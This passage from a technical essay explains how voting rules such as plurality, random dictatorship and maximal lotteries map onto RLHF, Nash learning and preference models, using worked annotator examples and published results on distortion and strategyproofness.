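The winner can also be a response that most annotators rank last, as ten of the nineteen do with the direct answer to the medicine question. With four responses, 26 percent of first choices can be enough to win, even if the other 74 percent of annotators rank the winner last. An annotator who gives only a first choice cannot report that an answer is dangerous.

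Near-duplicates make this worse by splitting the vote. Suppose the developer happens to sample two versions of the direct answer, and its seven supporters divide 4–3 between them. B and C now lead with six picks each, and both direct answers lose, although nobody has changed their mind about the medicine. In the reward model, the more popular direct answer goes from 0.15 points ahead of B to 0.41 points behind it. (Near-duplicates can distort Borda scores too, though not by splitting first choices.)

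Developers can reduce vote splitting by choosing the responses more carefully. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of generating responses to a separate set of everyday prompts. When they sampled four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. When they asked a model to write four responses together with diverse values, that rose to 60 percent. Their aim was to learn about a wider range of preferences, but the second method should also produce fewer near-duplicates. Some answers could still compete for the same supporters.

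Plurality also gives annotators a reason to lie. The six who rank C, B, A would get their last choice if everyone voted honestly. If two of them picked B instead, B would beat A by eight votes to seven. Annotators can't hurt a strong rival by ranking it lower, as they can under Borda, but they can gain by abandoning a favourite that seems likely to lose.

### Following a randomly chosen annotator

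Random dictatorship picks one annotator uniformly at random and follows that person's first choice. On the medicine question, users would see the direct answer 37 percent of the time and each of the others 32 percent of the time. With the eleven annotators whose majorities form a cycle, A would appear 45 percent of the time and B and C 27 percent each. The cycle does not affect these percentages because the method never compares responses head to head.

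Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by lying. An annotator's ballot matters only if the draw selects them, and in that case naming their true favourite gets them their best outcome.

Few voting rules are strategyproof. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) recounts, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a random mixture of two types: rules that depend on a single voter's ballot, and rules under which only two options can win. If the rule must also never select an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*,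 adds that treating all voters equally leaves exactly one rule, under which each voter has an equal chance of being the dictator.

That conclusion depends on the efficiency requirement. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) lists other strategyproof rules, including some that select each option with probability proportional to its Borda or Copeland score. But if every annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, the Borda version still selects B a third of the time, even though everyone prefers A.

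Gibbard's theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, which is doubtful when responses are nearly identical. A common remedy is to draw a second annotator to break the first one's ties, then a third if ties remain. According to Brandl, this version remains strategyproof and never selects a response that everyone considers worse than another.

### Training a model to do this

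A language model already samples its answers at random, so random dictatorship fits it more naturally than it fits an election. The simplest way to implement the rule is to train the model to imitate the chosen responses. If the model can represent any distribution, the imitation loss $-\sum_y w(y)\log \pi(y)$ is smallest when the model's probability of giving each response, $\pi(y)$, equals that response's share of first choices, $w(y)$.

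Reward-based training usually gives a more lopsided result. With $r(y) = \ln w(y)$, the solution to the standard objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, w(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model produces the three medical answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained model produces them in proportion to their first-choice shares, as random dictatorship would. Lowering $\beta$ moves the result toward plurality. The direct answer appears 70 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99.9 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.02$.

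Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output. Training then maximises the average of $r(y) - \log \pi(y)$, and the solution is $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$ whatever the starting model was. If the rewards are fitted to best-only picks, this solution is random dictatorship. In tests on two small models, a version of the method reduced the gap between the model's behaviour and the reward model's predictions by 29 and 41 percent. The model's output still depends on how the rewards are fitted. If the developer fitted them to the nineteen annotators' complete comparisons, the model would produce the direct answer about 27 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

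Pairwise votes don't determine how many annotators rank each response first, so no training method can work this out from those votes alone. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore look for the best approximation. A response's share of first choices can't exceed its share of the vote in its worst head-to-head contest, since everyone who ranks it first votes for it in every contest. On the medicine question, these limits are 7/19 for A, 9/19 for B and 10/19 for C. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to its limit, which gives 27 percent for A, 35 percent for B and 38 percent for C. This guarantees every response at least 73 percent of its first-choice share, but it also gives the highest probability to C, the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner always gets the highest probability under this method, because it is the only response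 whose limit can be above one half.

### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship solves vote splitting. If the direct answer's supporters divide 4–3 between two versions, the versions appear 21 and 16 percent of the time, and users still get a direct answer 37 percent of the time.

Random dictatorship only partly solves the problem of unpopular winners. The direct answer no longer wins every time, but more than a third of users still get it. An answer that one annotator in nineteen loves and the rest consider dangerous would appear about 5 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for poems, but it is hard to defend for advice about stopping medication. Two users with the same question may also get opposite advice by chance. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) remarks that voters may not be keen on the rule, and they could reasonably object for either reason.

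Random dictatorship ignores every preference below the first. Suppose each of the nineteen annotators has a different favourite, worth one point to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value the same second choice at 0.99 points. Random dictatorship never produces that second choice, so the average benefit is 1/19 of a point, or about 0.05. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that no strategyproof method can avoid results this bad in the worst case. With $k$ annotators, such a method can fall short of the best possible model by at least $(k-1)/k$. Such extreme disagreement may be rare, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found much smaller losses in four real datasets in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026).

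Proportional output has a drawback in ordinary cases too. Kim and colleagues tested their approximation on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for standard RLHF. But every film's probability of being recommended was at least 49 percent of the share of people who ranked it first, while RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. A slightly less proportional version was also much harder to manipulate. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points under RLHF.

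Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how likely annotators are to lie. Contractors who judge isolated prompts for an hourly wage have little reason to. Protection against lying would matter more if a company invited the public, or organised groups, to vote on how its model should answer political questions.

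## The case for randomising: maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery leaves the answer to chance only when no response beats every other, whereas random dictatorship does so whenever annotators have different favourites, even if almost all of them agree. No response beats every other among the eleven annotators, since majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A developer who always shows the same response must overrule one of those majorities. Supporters of lotteries consider any such choice arbitrary and would have the model vary its response, in proportions that no alternative can beat on average.

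### Solving the 11-annotator example

Two developers play a game in which each knows the annotators' rankings and secretly picks a response. The annotators vote between the two responses, and the winner takes points equal to the majority margin from the loser. A developer who always picks A loses one point each round to a rival who picks C. Always picking B loses five points to A, and always picking C loses five to B, so a careful player has to choose at random.

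A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the rival does. If $p(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $m_{yz}$ is the majority margin of $y$ over $z$, the requirement is

$$\sum_y p(y)\, m_{yz} \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every response } z.$$

A maximal lottery only needs to be checked against single responses, because its margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the responses in that mixture. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists for any finite list of responses.

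Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the probabilities of A, B and C. The eleven annotators' margins are 5 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which gives three conditions:

- The lottery doesn't lose to A if $c - 5b \ge 0$.
- It doesn't lose to B if $5a - 5c \ge 0$.
- It doesn't lose to C if $5b - a \ge 0$.

Together they require $a \ge c \ge 5b \ge a$, so $a = c = 5b$. The only solution is 5/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 5/11 for C. This lottery ties with every response. Against A, for example, C gains 1 × 5/11 and B loses 5 × 1/11, which cancel.

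C has the lowest Borda score of the three, but the lottery selects it as often as A because C is the only response that beats A. C beats A by just one vote, while B loses to A by five, so the lottery must select C five times as often as B to avoid losing to A. In any cycle of three, a response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two responses, so it does not measure the response's own support.

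A defender of Borda has good reason to object. If the model always gives A, 45 percent of the annotators get their first choice and 27 percent get their last. Under the lottery, an annotator has about a 36 percent chance of each. The lottery makes the average annotator worse off in order to avoid overruling a 6–5 majority. (Nash learning, the training method based on these lotteries, does have a strong worst-case guarantee about average benefit, which the next section explains.)

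When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it. A lottery that sometimes selected something else would tie with the Condorcet winner when it selected that winner and lose to it the rest of the time, so it would lose on average. On the medicine question, the maximal lottery therefore always selects C, the referral, because C wins both of its pairwise comparisons 10–9.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, A does at least as well as B against every response, and better against B itself, so any lottery that included B would lose to one that replaced B with A. Near-duplicates also have little effect on the result. If everyone ranked a copy of C directly below C, the copy would get no probability and the other three responses would keep theirs. Under Copeland, the same copy pushed A out of the tie for first place.

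Maura-Rivero and colleagues make the larger claim that maximal lotteries get around Arrow's theorem. They rely on a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt about rules that compare lotteries instead of single responses. Under some conditions on people's preferences among lotteries, exactly one such rule treats everyone alike and satisfies versions of unanimity and independence. A maximal lottery is one to which no other lottery is preferred under this rule. The result is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which assumes that collective preferences contain no cycles. Collective preferences under this rule can contain them, and Brandl and Brandt's result guarantees only that some lottery is unbeaten.

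This form of independence is weaker than a developer might expect, because the selected response can still depend on an option the lottery rarely picks. If the developer deletes B from the 11-annotator example, C beats A 6–5 and C's probability rises from 45 to 100 percent.

### From voting theory to language models

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. The idea reached machine learning through work on algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons, where Dudík and colleagues used it in 2015 and named it the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to language models in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

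Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of Nash learning, without a KL penalty, is the maximal lottery. With $N$ annotators and no ties in their rankings, the share who prefer $y$ to $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m_{yz}}{2N}.$$

A game whose payoff is the probability of being preferred therefore has the same solution as one whose payoff is the majority margin. This also holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. It can fail if they tend to pick the first response, so developers need to shuffle the order of the responses.

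### How Nash learning works

Training begins with a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that an annotator prefers the first. Because it handles each pair separately, it can predict that 73 percent prefer A to B, 73 percent prefer B to C and 55 percent prefer C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Munos and colleagues built a preference model for summaries. They instructed a language model to act as an expert rater and answer "1" or "2", then used its score for one of those answers as the prediction. Such a model can predict a different winner when the two responses swap places, and shuffling them during training only partly fixes this.

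The preference model then referees a game between two language models, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and each tries to produce the one annotators would prefer. Both pay a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

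Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average chance that a response from $\pi$ is preferred to one from $\pi'$. At the equilibrium both players use the same distribution $\pi^*$, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

This has the same form as the solution for standard RLHF, but with the response's chance of beating the trained model in place of the reward. If the starting model gives the three responses in the 11-annotator example equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium is about 51 percent A, 21 percent B and 28 percent C. As $\beta$ shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the maximal lottery.

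Nobody can solve these equations directly for every possible text, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes against its own current version. In each round the model generates several responses to a prompt. The preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more probable. Ignoring the penalty, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big),$$

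where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

$P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is a Borda score computed against the responses the model currently gives. Standard RLHF differs mainly in computing Borda scores against a fixed set of responses. On the medicine question, B (the balanced answer) leads at first because it does so well against A (the direct answer). But A loses to both B and C, so it becomes rarer each round. Once A falls below 20 percent of the model's responses, C has more average support than B, and training moves towards C, the Condorcet winner.

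When majorities cycle, the successive models may never settle down. When the model mostly gives A, training pushes it towards C, and then from C towards B. The usual guarantee applies to the average of all the models produced during training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, for their version, this average is within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the equilibrium after $T$ rounds. To use this guarantee, a developer would have to keep every model and pick one at random for each response. The chatbot experiments below instead test the model from a single round, after at most three rounds of training.

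### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it to name its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from imaginary voters and trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method.

The first test used the five voters from the colour example, in which Borda selects red although a majority ranks blue first. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained with self-play almost always answered blue. With green removed from the options, both models answered blue, so the unpopular third option changed the result only under RLHF.

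The second population had three equal groups whose combined preferences formed a majority cycle. The self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, as the maximal lottery requires. The RLHF model always answered green, although nothing in the data favoured green.

The first result shows convincingly that the two methods follow different voting rules. The result for the cycle is less convincing. To keep self-play exploring, the researchers replaced 10 percent of each training batch with an equal mix of the three colours and raised a setting that rewards varied output. Both changes push the model towards equal thirds, which was also the correct answer. A lopsided cycle such as the 11-annotator example, where the correct answer is 45, 9 and 45 percent, would have been a better test.

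The set-up was also simpler than real training. Self-play used exact percentages from the data instead of a trained preference model's predictions, and neither method included a KL penalty. Each response was a single word, so the test does not show whether self-play finds the right mixture among long answers that nobody has compared.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that reads two responses together becomes expensive with many responses, because it must process every pair. Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost with what they call a general preference model. Like a reward model, it processes each response once, but it assigns several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, a response $y$ gets two coordinates, $v_1(y)$ and $v_2(y)$, and the predicted chance that $y$ beats $z$ is

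$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(v_1(y)\,v_2(z) - v_2(y)\,v_1(z)\big).$$

If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with $v_1$ as the reward. If both coordinates can vary, the model can also represent cycles. Placing A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0.98) and C at (−1, −0.18) reproduces the three majorities of 73, 73 and 55 percent in the 11-annotator example. With enough coordinates, the model can match any pattern of pairwise preferences.

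Two coordinates cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. Seen from the origin, the responses in a cycle lie in directions that go all the way round, but a response can only beat those on one side of it. More coordinates can solve this, though Huang and colleagues argue that no fixed number works reliably for every cycle. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the formula:

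$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z) + \text{cyclic term}(y,z)\big)$$

The design uses the same idea as splitting majority margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part. A response with a high enough reward can beat every member of a cycle, while the cyclic term describes the contests among those members. But Huang and colleagues found that the cyclic term's coordinates did not average to zero, although their theory requires it, so this term probably captured some of the ranking too.

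A model that fits cyclic preferences accurately cannot be reduced to a single reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) is about this conflict between fitting preferences and keeping them representable by a reward. In the 11-annotator example, guessing 50 percent for every contest gives an average loss of 0.693. A preference model that predicts all three shares correctly lowers the loss to 0.620, while the best Bradley–Terry rewards lower it only to 0.678, about a fifth of the possible improvement. But the rewards give the developer an order, which is useful for choosing the best of several responses or filtering out bad ones. With the more accurate model, the developer still has to decide what to do about the cycle.

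To test whether their general preference model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets, of 216 to 363 examples, from UltraFeedback, where an AI model had rated responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which, for instance, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. They then labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. The general preference model predicted 100 percent of the labels in all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50 to 63 percent.

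Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the Bradley–Terry model to random guessing is too harsh for three of the four datasets. Any ranking must get at least one pair wrong in each cycle of three, so the best score a reward model could achieve is 67 percent. They also drew their test comparisons from the same datasets they used for training, so perfect accuracy is weak evidence that a model would recognise cycles among new responses.

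Huang and colleagues used the same method and added a fourth response that was better than the other three on every selected criterion. The models first learned to recognise this response and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than the general preference model, and its final accuracy was higher.

These experiments show that both designs can represent a cycle when the data contain one. They provide no evidence that annotators' preferences cycle, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair. An annotator who weighed honesty and helpfulness together might rank the same three responses consistently.

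### Results on ordinary preference data

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better response. Starting from Gemma-2B, the general preference model averaged 82.3 percent and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9 percent. Starting from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged 91.9 and 90.6 percent respectively.

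The advantage almost disappeared on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that mostly asks for the best of four responses. These are the average scores that Huang and colleagues report, using the better of two sizes for each cyclic model:

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

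The hybrid model leads by about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. In one Llama setting, removing a feature meant to stabilise the hybrid model raised its average by 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several correct answers, but with Llama it led Bradley–Terry on these by one percentage point. Judging by the reported percentages, this appears to be a single question out of 102.

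Both groups then used their preference models to train chatbots by self-play. Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained chatbots' responses with its own. After three rounds with the smaller preference models and an existing self-play method, the chatbot trained with the general preference model won 45.6 percent of comparisons, and the one trained with Bradley–Terry rewards won 42.1 percent. But the first chatbot's responses were 17 percent longer, and AI judges tend to favour length. After a correction for length, the first chatbot scored 36.1 percent and the Bradley–Terry chatbot 40.0 percent.

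Huang and colleagues report clearer gains. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts that GPT-4 Turbo also judged, their full method won 46.8 percent of comparisons, against 42.1 percent for ordinary self-play with the general preference model and 40.9 percent with Bradley–Terry. The full method changes the weights of the hybrid model's two parts during training. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round and 42 percent of its normal weight in the third, when the ranking part has 158 percent. Emphasising the cyclic part first gave worse results. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from representing cycles.

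These benchmarks score a chatbot on whether an AI judge prefers its responses. They don't measure whether the chatbot varies its responses when human majorities cycle, and that variation is the main reason for wanting a maximal lottery.

### When the equilibrium is a mixture

Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, assuming that no pair of responses is tied and the KL penalty is negligible. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium is that single response. Otherwise, the equilibrium includes at least three responses. A mixture of two cannot be an equilibrium, because the one that wins their head-to-head contest would beat the mixture.

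A cycle alone therefore doesn't lead to a mixture. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote. The equilibrium is to give the fourth response every time.

A prompt has so many possible responses that no single one is likely to beat all the others, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that there can still be a set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. For example, there may be a set of good summaries of the French Revolution that each beat every summary outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium uses only responses from the smallest such set, though it may not use all of them. In their example, four responses all belong to one cycle. The equilibrium uses three of them a third of the time each and never uses the fourth, even though the fourth beats one of the three by two to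 one.

Sauermann showed that when rankings are completely random, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues show that the probability falls at nearly the same rate under the Luce model, provided the differences in quality between responses stay within fixed limits. They conclude that Nash learning will usually produce a mixture of responses and so preserve minority preferences.

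Like their theorem on cycles, that conclusion applies to a small panel's votes and not to the wider population. Under the Luce model, the population has a Condorcet winner whenever one response is strictly the best. A preference model trained on many annotators' preferences across many prompts may come closer to the population's preferences than to any panel's. If it does, the equilibrium is to always choose the strictly best response, which standard RLHF would also select.

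A mixture also does not necessarily protect minorities. On the medicine question, nine of the nineteen annotators prefer the balanced answer to the referral, but the equilibrium never gives the balanced answer. Nash learning gives people on the losing side of a clear majority no more than any other Condorcet method does.

### Objections to lotteries

Users may want consistent answers, and could reasonably distrust a model that gives different advice when they ask the same question twice or compare notes with a friend. A supporter of lotteries can reply that language models already vary their wording, and that a lottery changes the substance only when every available response would lose to another. The developer could also make one draw per user, so that each person always gets the same response. That would help with matters of taste, but not much with medical or legal advice, where two people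 in the same position could still get different answers by chance.

Others object that the probabilities don't match people's first choices. In the 11-annotator example, B and C are each the first choice of three people, but the lottery picks C five times as often as B. Defenders reply that a maximal lottery is designed so that no alternative would beat it on average, not to be proportional. A developer who wants each group to get its share can use random dictatorship instead.

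A response's probability can also rise when an annotator ranks it lower. Suppose one of the five ABC annotators falsely reports BAC. A's win over B shrinks from 8–3 to 7–4, and the lottery becomes 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C. A's probability rises from 45 to 56 percent, and the annotator who lied gets their favourite more often and their last choice less often. Annotators would find this hard to exploit, since they would need to know that a cycle exists and roughly how large each majority is, but a rule that lets a response gain by losing support is still difficult to defend.

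Many applications run the model at a temperature of zero, which always picks the most probable next word, so the model cannot randomise between answers. In the 11-annotator example it would give either A or C every time, depending on a tiny difference left over from training, and the cycle would again end in an arbitrary choice. A developer can avoid this by sampling at the temperature used in training, or by making the random draw outside the model. If neither is possible, ranked pairs is the better choice, because there is at least a stated reason for which majority it overrules.

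Finally, a small change in the votes can greatly change the maximal lottery. If one of the three CAB annotators switched to ACB, A would beat C 6–5 and become the Condorcet winner. Its probability would rise from 45 to 100 percent, while its Borda score would rise by only one vote. The KL penalty makes the trained model more stable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives all three responses equally often, the same switch raises A's probability from 51 to 63 percent. However, the trained model then no longer follows the maximal lottery, and some single responses can beat it on average.

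## The case for measuring strength of preference or training several models

Plurality, Borda, Condorcet methods and maximal lotteries all count a vote the same no matter how much the annotator cares. Some researchers think this limitation matters more than the choice of rule. They would either collect information on how strong annotators' preferences are or train several models instead of one for everyone.

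### Equal votes, unequal benefits

On the medicine question, ten annotators prefer C (the referral) to B (the balanced answer), and nine prefer B to C. Suppose a developer could measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each annotator benefits from a response. Two populations with very different benefit scores could cast these same votes.

| Population | Each of the ten gains from C | Each of the nine gains from B | Response with more total benefit |
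|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.5 | B, by 3.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.1 | C, by 4.1 |

Both populations can hold exactly the same nineteen rankings, so collecting full rankings would not reveal which one the developer has.

Inconsistent choices offer some hope. People who barely care about a choice may pick either response, while people who care a lot will nearly always pick the same one, so the vote shares should contain some information about strength. To model this, let $u(y)$ be an annotator's benefit from response $y$, and suppose that the annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

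$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y)-u(z))\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately. The number $\kappa$ sets how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. With $\kappa = 4.6$, an annotator comparing the best and worst possible responses picks the best one 99 percent of the time.

Even then, votes can fail to show which response brings more benefit. Suppose 10 percent of people get a benefit of 1 from response X and nothing from Y, while the other 90 percent get 0.048 from Y and nothing from X. If the first group picks X 99 percent of the time and the second picks Y about 55 percent of the time, the overall vote is a tie, even though the average benefit is 0.1 from X and only 0.043 from Y. If X and Y are swapped, the vote is still a tie, but Y is the better response.

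The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep near zero and flattens farther out. If someone cares twenty times as much about a choice, their probability of choosing the option they prefer is not twenty times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises with any curve that isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the vote share would rise in proportion to the average difference in benefit, so counting votes would be enough.

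### How much benefit a voting rule can lose

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit a voting rule delivers. In the example, a rule that picks Y delivers 0.043 when 0.1 was available, a ratio of about 2.3.

The classical theory assumes that people always vote for the response they prefer, however slight the preference. Under this assumption, Borda and every Condorcet method have infinite distortion, and the best rule without randomness is plurality, whose distortion grows with the square of the number of responses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat plurality's first place as a weakness of the classical framework, since few voting theorists would recommend that rule. They assume instead that people choose inconsistently, following the formula above, and find much lower distortion.

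If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited annotators. Nash learning, which trains a model towards the maximal lottery, achieves exactly this figure. Without a KL penalty, standard RLHF and DPO select the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is always higher than $D(\kappa)$ with three or more responses, but at most its square.

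| $\kappa$ | Best response beats worst | Nash learning | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large $\kappa$, Borda's distortion is at least about $\kappa$, twice the figure for Nash learning. Its exact value is unknown. (Gölz and colleagues call $\kappa$ the temperature and write it as $\beta$. It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ that sets the KL penalty.)

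The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. When everyone votes for their preferred response almost every time, a weak preference produces the same votes as a strong one. Some inconsistency helps distinguish the two.

The limit on all methods comes from extending the example with X and Y to include many more responses that each person values exactly as they value Y. Every contest is then a tie, so the votes don't show which response is X, and a method that guesses will almost always pick a different one.

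The proof that Nash learning reaches this limit is short. For benefits between 0 and 1, two straight lines bound the logistic curve, which gives

$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u-v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac{1}{2}}{\kappa}.$$

The right side contains no curve, so it can be averaged over the whole population. Let $W$ be the average benefit from the Nash-trained model and $W^*$ the highest average benefit any model could deliver. The trained model never loses on average to any alternative, including the one that delivers $W^*$. Its expected vote share against that alternative is therefore at least one half, so

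$$0 \;\le\; \kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{4}W - \ell W^*\right), \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{W^*}{W} \le \frac{1}{4\ell} = D(\kappa).$$

Borda guarantees only that the winner does well against the average opponent, not against the best one. The proof therefore needs the inequality twice, which produces the square.

More comparisons per annotator would let a method look for patterns within each person's answers. However, Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any rule under which a response that loses every contest gets no more than an equal share of the probability. Borda and maximal lotteries are such rules. If the minority who love X were slightly smaller, X would lose every contest and still bring more than twice the average benefit of any other response. To serve that minority, a developer must overrule the majority in every contest.

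### What changes under a KL penalty

A KL penalty may prevent the model from always giving the response with the highest reward, and the order of the other responses then matters too. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ under such a penalty.

The construction also works with moderate numbers. Take $\kappa = 4.6$ and three responses. For 96 percent of people, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth nothing. For the other 4 percent, Y is worth 1 and X and Z are worth nothing. Suppose 98 percent of the responses in the comparison data are Z and 1 percent each are X and Y, so almost every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. Y wins 4.9 percent of its comparisons with Z, mostly because of the 4 percent who prefer it, and X wins 4.4 percent. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X has nearly five times the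 average benefit and 69 percent of people would choose it over Y.

This doesn't matter if the trained model can produce Z. But if the starting model almost never produces Z, and the penalty keeps Z rare, RLHF moves the model towards Y rather than X. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between X and Y, and moves the model towards X. Its guarantee of $D(\kappa)$ holds for any starting model, any penalty strength and any way of choosing the pairs, as long as the benchmark is the best model that stays equally close to the starting model.

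The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the responses the starting model gives. Developers usually sample the responses for comparison from a recent version of the model, which should keep the mismatch small. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when both sets of responses come from the same distribution.

### What a worst-case bound leaves open

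A method with a better worst-case guarantee may not give better results on ordinary data. For example, the maximal lottery for the eleven annotators leaves the average annotator worse off than always giving A, the Borda winner. Nash learning protects against the worst population, which may be very different from the developer's own.

The ratio also depends on what counts as zero benefit. If X and Y each gave everyone a further 0.5, the votes would stay the same, but the ratio between their average benefits would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. The theory assumes that benefits are comparable between people and that everyone has the same $\kappa$, but a careless annotator's votes look the same as those of someone who is indifferent between X and Y.

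A high average benefit also doesn't guarantee that a response is fair. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them, an approach called Nash welfare, would choose the first. Even a developer who knew exactly how much everyone cared would have to decide how to combine that information.

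### Asking annotators for more

One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is strongly divided, since both split evenly. Halpern and colleagues describe studies by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Both studies assume that preferences depend linearly on features of the responses, so an annotator's answer about one pair also gives information about their preferences between other pairs.

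Without such structure, two answers may not be enough. Suppose everyone in the example with X and Y answered the same question twice, with independent errors. About 28 percent would choose X both times and 28 percent would choose Y both times, compared with 25 percent each if nobody cared. The developer would learn that some people feel strongly, but not which side they are on. A third answer would show that they favor X, because 18 percent would choose X all three times and 15 percent would choose Y all three times. In practice people remember their answers, so the repeated questions would have to be disguised.

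Developers could also ask annotators to pick the best of three responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such picks reveal essentially everything about the distribution of preferences, again under structural conditions. In the example, if the third response is one that everyone values as they value Y, all three pairwise contests are still ties. But if annotators' picks follow the softmax formula, X gets 36 percent of the best-of-three picks and the other two get 32 percent each. If 10 percent of people strongly disliked X and the rest slightly preferred it, X would still get 35 percent, so a developer would need thousands of picks on a single prompt to tell these cases apart.

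Annotation software can record response times at no extra cost. These times can carry information about strength of preference that the votes leave out, presumably because people take longer to decide when the options are close. They also depend on the length of the responses being compared and the annotator's reading speed, so a developer would need to correct for both.

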